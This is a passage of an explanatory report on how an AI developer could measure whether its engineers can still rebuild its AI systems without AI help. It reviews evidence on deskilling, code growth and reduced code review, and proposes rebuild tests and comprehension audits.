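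Leaks can shorten the times, because past participants talk about the task and parts of the old design may turn up in public software. To check for this, the tester can prepare two equally hard versions of the reference task, use one every year and keep the other sealed until year 3. If new teams then take six days on the reused version and ten on the sealed one, leaks have cut the time by about 40%, and the sealed version gives the better estimate of the people factor. A few teams should try both versions in year 0, under strict secrecy, to confirm that they are equally hard.

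The company should get credit for better documentation, but it can hide a loss of skill. If new documents halve the time a rebuild takes while people become half as fast, rebuilding the current stack will take as long as before. When Raff tried to reproduce machine learning papers, he finished the most readable ones several times faster than average, so the effect of documentation could easily be large enough to matter. Teams working on the reference stack should therefore get only its original documents, even if somebody has since written a better guide.

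Changes in staff can lengthen the average without anyone becoming slower. Suppose experienced engineers working alone rebuild a component in 10 days and newcomers need 20. In year 0, three-quarters of those tested are experienced, and by year 3 only a quarter are. The geometric mean rises from 11.9 days to 16.8, a people factor of 1.41, although neither group's times have changed. A company that wants to know whether it could still rebuild its stack should use the 1.41, because it reflects the people the company now employs. To find out whether using AI erodes individual skill, it should compare each group's times in year 0 and year 3.

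Biologists have a similar problem when one observer replaces another partway through a long series of animal counts. *Reliability of animal counts and implications for the interpretation of trends* simulates several patterns of observer change to find how many years of counts each would require. A company could run a similar simulation before committing to a schedule.

The hardest problem may be that some people will decline to take part. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has already struggled to recruit developers willing to work without AI. If the engineers who depend on AI most refuse, the results will look better as dependence grows.

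Suppose the tester chooses ten engineers at random, three refuse, and the rest take 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20 days. The median of the seven times is 10 days. The median for all ten would be 13.5 days if the three who refused were slower than everyone else, and 8.5 days if they were faster. The company can report that range without guessing why anyone refused. Making the tests part of the job, like being on call, would deal with refusals better than any statistical correction could. It might also make some participants resentful, so the tester should keep individual results away from managers who decide on pay. De Vesine and Luck (2025), in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, warn that measures of rare events such as incidents can create perverse incentives, and a rebuild test that affected bonuses would clearly carry that risk.

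### Plotting rebuild times against automation

If the people factor rises, the company will want to know whether AI is the cause. It could start by plotting rebuild times against a measure of automation, such as the share of development work that AI leads.

The plot's vertical axis should be logarithmic, so that every doubling looks the same size. Each team should have its own dot, because yearly averages hide how much the teams differ. The reference and current stacks need different symbols. Since skills probably take time to fade, the horizontal axis might show average automation over the year before the test. The company also has to use the same definition of automation throughout. For example, Anthropic's figures of 80% and 90% for AI-written code include different kinds of code, so switching between them would look like a jump in automation.

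Even if the plot is very tidy, a few years of data can't separate AI's effect on the reference time from the effects of other things that rise steadily over the same period. Suppose AI leads 10%, 30%, 50%, 65% and 80% of the work in five successive years, and the typical reference time is 10, 12, 13, 17 and 18 days. The correlation between AI's share and the logarithm of the time is 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But the correlation between the time and the calendar year is also 0.98. Anything else that rose steadily over those years, such as the number of employees or the age of the reference hardware, would correlate with the time about as well.

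Comparing groups that adopted AI at different times gives better evidence than the correlation. Suppose AI took over most of the data-pipeline work in year 1 but little of the serving work until year 4. Between years 0 and 3, the pipeline engineers' reference time rises from 10 days to 18, a factor of 1.8, and the serving engineers' rises from 10 to 12, a factor of 1.2. Hiring, ageing hardware and other company-wide changes should have affected both groups, so dividing 1.8 by 1.2 leaves an extra slowdown of 1.5 times for the pipeline engineers. Something else could still have happened to the pipeline group in those years, such as the departure of its best engineers.

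An experiment would be better still. The company could choose half its engineers at random to work without AI one day a week, then time both groups on the reference stack after a year or two. If the group with regular practice were clearly faster, the company would know that practice preserves skill, and roughly how much. It would give up the extra work those engineers could have done with AI on those days, which might be a lot at the leading AI companies.

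### A yearly schedule

A large developer could manage the following schedule, which keeps the tests short enough to use many teams.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The tester runs the stored reference copy, freezes a copy of the current component, and sets the pass marks |
| February | The tester draws 20 engineers at random from those who have never taken part, forms ten pairs, and counts refusals |
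| March and April | Each pair rebuilds the reference component and then the current one, with a time limit for each |
| May | The tester calculates the two factors and their confidence intervals, including unfinished attempts as censored times |
| Autumn, every third year | A larger team rebuilds a small but complete stack |

If the reference component takes about five days and the current one about ten, the tests will take the ten pairs 300 person-days, or 2,400 person-hours. The hypothetical 85-day rebuild took 2,944 person-hours, so a year of component tests would take less labor than one full rebuild. But six rounds need 120 engineers who are new to the task, so a smaller company would have to run fewer teams or bring some people back for a different version.

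The full rebuild, included to catch work that belongs to no single component, is almost useless for showing a trend. With a log-scale spread of 0.5, one full rebuild would have to take four times as long as another before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The component tests can detect much smaller changes. The next table assumes the same spread of 0.5, an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, with a correction for small samples. The last column is based on a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the reference times from six yearly rounds.

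| New teams each year | Smallest change detectable between two rounds | Smallest steady rise detectable over six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 times | 19% a year |
| 10 | 1.9 times | 11% a year |
| 20 | 1.6 times | 8% a year |

With ten teams, the company could notice within a year if people had become half as fast. It would not detect a steady 11% annual rise in rebuild times until the sixth round, when rebuilds would take 1.7 times as long as in the first. The same ten teams could detect a stack factor of about 1.5 in a single round, if results for the same team typically vary by 0.3 on the log scale.

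Anything that affects every team in the same year, such as unusually clear instructions, would make the trend harder to detect. If such effects had a log-scale spread of only 0.1, the smallest steady rise detectable with ten teams over six rounds would be about 18% a year, which would make the rebuild time in the last round 2.3 times that in the first. Adding more teams each year would help only a little, because they would all share the same instructions.

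Waiting for a statistically clear trend can therefore allow serious losses. *Population ecology and the management of whale watching operations* estimates that a change of about 1.8% a year in one dolphin population would take 12 yearly surveys to detect. If the change were a decline, about a fifth of the animals would be gone by then. A company could instead agree in advance on a modest response to a weak warning. For example, if the estimated people factor passed 1.3 in two consecutive rounds, it could give engineers more practice without AI and double the number of teams in the next round, even though 1.3 is well below what ten teams can reliably detect.

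## What does the evidence so far say about people working without AI?

No one has published measurements of how long people take to rebuild an AI system without AI help. The closest evidence comes from studies of programmers and doctors working without AI, and from records of how much code people write and review. Most of this evidence covers tasks that take minutes or hours.

### Experienced programmers on their own software

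METR (2026) ran the two trials that come closest to a rebuild test, because experienced programmers worked on software they already knew and recorded how long each task took. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) reports that the developers still believed AI had made them faster. A company that asked its engineers how long they would need without AI could therefore get badly wrong answers.

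The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who returned, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

These results compare work with and without AI, so they can't show whether people have become slower without it. Taken at face value, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 among the returning developers. A 31% drop in the time taken by AI-assisted work would explain that change on its own, as would a 45% rise in the time taken by unaided work. Better tools are a far more likely explanation than slower developers, but the trial can't rule out some loss of speed, because the developers chose new tasks each time.

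METR no longer trusts the size of the speedup either. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks they had chosen. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI.

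Pay probably explains part of this, since the first trial paid $150 an hour. METR thinks the main reason is that developers now expect more from AI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes this kind of trial as unreliable for measuring speedups, partly because many developers now run several AI agents at once and can't easily say how long any one task took.

A human rebuild test would avoid the problem of simultaneous agents, but people could still refuse to work without AI. The tasks missing from METR's data are probably those that take people longest without AI, so the data probably underestimate how long unaided work takes. If the tester sets the task, people can't leave out the hard parts. METR is considering fixed tasks too, along with shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay.

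### Learning new code with an AI assistant

People rebuilding a stack would also need to understand code that AI had written for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much programmers learn when they code with AI help. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could ask a chat assistant for help, and it could give them complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

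The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the total, though Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%. If AI had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because much of a rebuild would be finding out why new software doesn't work.

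The two groups took about the same time on average, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Those four times are censored at 35 minutes, so the comparison probably understates the time AI saved.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
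| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. Still, a company couldn't assume that two engineers who merged the same AI-written code knew it equally well.

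Anthropic, where Tamkin works, calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Immediately after the half-hour session, the study measured what people had learned. It didn't test whether they had lost existing skills or time them on a later task without AI.

In the study's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't allowed to use AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, which showed that people in the group without AI were following the rule. A rebuild lasting weeks would give people many more opportunities to break the rule, so the tester needs network logs or recordings to check that they follow it.

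*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports similar results from other controlled experiments. AI often improves people's immediate work but leaves their later unaided ability the same or lower, depending on how they use it. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for such differences over a longer period by following 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Yao then linked these users to two international contests that supervise entrants in person and forbid AI. The results fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude people who use it to replace practice. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because people choose whether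 to compete. But it supports testing people without AI, because the two kinds of user can produce the same work when they have AI.

### Doctors after AI arrived

The best-known evidence that experienced people get worse after using AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off.

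The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, carried out both sets. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

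The design leaves room for other explanations. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and there was no comparison group during the same months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the season, longer-term trends or a change in patients could have contributed. The later patients were somewhat younger and included more men. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

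It also isn't clear that the doctors lost a skill. Three months seems a short time for people with decades of practice to forget how to find adenomas. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software's prompts. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

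A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

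| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, not much smaller than the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. Some did very few examinations in the last phase, including one who did only 14.

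The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once people stop using AI. If so, a team rebuilding an AI system without AI help would soon get back into practice. But Pedersen and colleagues didn't observe a loss followed by a recovery in their trial, and nobody appears to have timed how fast people relearn a skill after relying on AI.

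Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". But doctors might have improved over those three years anyway, so steady rates could hide a loss of skill.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods with the software switched off. This may be the most useful proposal in this debate for AI companies.

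### A simulation of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used a computer simulation to estimate how much practice without AI people need to maintain their ability. In the simulation, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserved most of it. Nobody has tested this on a real workforce.

Their main equation describes how ability changes over time:

change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

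Here H is ability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people hand to AI. The first part of the first equation is learning through practice, at a speed set by α, and the second part is forgetting through disuse, at a speed set by β. In the second equation, people hand over more work when AI is better than they are and when others are doing the same.

In the simulation, a small improvement in AI can cause a large loss of human ability. When AI reaches 85% of expert level, human ability settles at about 0.59, but at 90% it settles at 0.16. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks themselves leaves them with 92% more ability than in the simulation's baseline, which is different from keeping 92% of their ability. If ability fell to 0.40 in the baseline, it would be 0.77 with the requirement, and if it fell to 0.20, it would be only 0.38.

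How much the rule helps depends heavily on how fast people learn compared with how fast they forget. The figures below come from solving the equation above for the level at which ability stops changing, assuming a fixed share of work is done without AI.

| Work done without AI | Learning 5 times as fast as forgetting | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% of full ability | 90% | 95% |
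| 20% | 23% | 61% | 80% |
| 10% | 1% | 15% | 56% |

Nobody has measured this ratio for engineers who build AI systems, so a company can't know whether one day a week of unaided work would preserve most of its staff's skill or very little of it.

The evidence behind the forgetting rates is also thin. Park and colleagues estimated each of four rates from a single result, one of which was the fall in adenoma detection in Poland, so their simulation isn't independent support for that study. Another rate rests on an experiment in which 38% of airline pilots failed tests of basic situational awareness after long use of autopilots. Park and colleagues treated this as a 38% loss of ability, which is a very rough conversion. The same pilots had kept their manual flying skills well. Programmers might similarly remember how to write code but get worse at working out what a large system is doing.

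In the model, people also recover extremely slowly from a severe loss of ability. This result follows from the assumption that people with little ability learn slowly, not from observations of anyone trying to recover. Most engineers now at AI companies wrote code by hand until recently, so they would start with much more ability than the simulated people who have lost nearly all of theirs.

### More code, and less comment on each line

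There is firmer evidence that the amount of code is growing. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories (collections of code) from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before the coding agents they could detect came into use, with the nine months to June 2026.

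Among 337 regular contributors, the median number of lines of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 to 17,700. It rose by 202% for those with detectable AI use and by 132% for the rest. By the last quarter, about 17% of all submitted changes showed traces of AI. The share made with AI is probably higher, since many tools leave no trace.

People still approved most changes. About 80% of merged changes without detectable AI use had a review from someone other than the author, about the same as in 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers were leaving 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in 2024 on changes without detectable AI use, and 36% as many on changes with it.

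Reviewers may be putting in as much effort as before, since they seem to be writing about as many comments in total, but on far more code. Contributors with detectable AI use submitted 3.02 times as much code as before, and AI-assisted changes received 0.36 times as many comments per line. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 times as many comments in total. For contributors without detectable AI use, the corresponding figures are 2.32 and 0.46, which also give about 1.1. The calculation is rough because the comment rates cover more people than the code figures do.

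Review was much rarer for accounts that submit changes in bulk with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and under 30% at the lowest point in 2026. The accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

None of this shows how large the finished systems are. Bodkin and colleagues counted the lines inserted and deleted in each change, so replacing 1,000 lines with 1,000 new ones counts as 2,000 lines of code but leaves the system the same size. They also included automatically generated files. Open-source projects may also differ from private ones.

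Growth inside the leading companies may be even faster, as Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code suggests. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone would have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output if the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. If AI writes longer code for the same job, a rebuild team could write a shorter version, and the number of lines would overstate the work of rebuilding.

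The paper also quotes staff at AI companies who say people there are reading less of the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He also thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models carry out. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said Anthropic had reached a stage where automated checks review the work and people deal with exceptions.

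These statements come from people close to the work, but each is one person's account. They are better evidence of changing habits than of lost ability, since someone who no longer reads code may still be able to read it.

### Grading explanations

In the same paper, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test understanding more directly. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and studies it before telling the team. At a meeting called on short notice, perhaps 90 minutes long, the people responsible then explain the work without AI help. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

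The auditor grades five areas: design, how the software behaves, and the team's process, main findings and analysis of results. For each important question, at least one person has to know the answer. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already understands. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure stops the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has dealt with the problem.

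A fictional example, which an AI model drafted and the researchers edited, shows what an audit might catch. A team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team leader describes the design well and says the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, another member discovers that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Colleagues had reviewed every change, so counting reviews would not have revealed the problem.

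Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many randomly chosen audits a company would need. If a team can't explain a fraction f of its work, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When f is 10%, it takes 22 audits to reach 90%.

They estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 150 hours of company staff time and about 1,000 hours of auditor time. The yearly component tests described earlier would take 2,400 hours of staff time, so audits would interrupt much less work. No company has piloted the audits yet.

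An audit grades a team's explanations but doesn't time a rebuild. A team could explain its cluster software clearly and still need months to write it again, especially if its members had only ever directed an AI to write such code. A team that can't explain its software would almost certainly need longer. A company could find out how well the grades predict rebuild times by auditing teams shortly before they take part in a component test.

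Bodkin and colleagues propose that when an expert leaves, the people who continue the work should have a set period to regain the missing knowledge. They consider two months reasonable for important systems, but nobody has measured whether people could meet that deadline.

### Slower people or larger systems

Few of these findings bear equally on both causes of longer rebuilds.

| Evidence | Cause it bears on | How near it is to a timed rebuild |
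|---|---|---|
| METR's trials | Neither on its own, because the tools and tasks changed too | Nearest: real software and recorded times, but short tasks |
| Shen and Tamkin | Mainly systems that staff don't understand, and possibly slower people | Programming, but a quiz on new material |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Slower people: possible loss | Experienced people at work, but in medicine |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Slower people: no clear loss | The same |
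| Park and colleagues | Slower people | A simulation |
| Bodkin and colleagues, code and review | Larger systems, with less human comment on each line | AI software, but no rebuild |

The effect that Shen and Tamkin found could slow a rebuild in two ways. If engineers never learn how the current software works because AI wrote it, they will take longer to rebuild the current stack but not a reference stack that people wrote years ago. If they also get too little practice at finding errors, they will take longer to rebuild both.

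The evidence that the amount of code has grown is much stronger than the evidence that people have lost skill. An AI company that had to rebuild its stack today should probably worry more about how much unfamiliar software it has than about whether its experienced engineers can still program. This could change as more of its staff are people who learned their jobs with AI from the start. But nobody has measured how much longer a rebuild takes when a stack doubles in size, so even the evidence on code growth isn't yet enough to estimate rebuild time in days.
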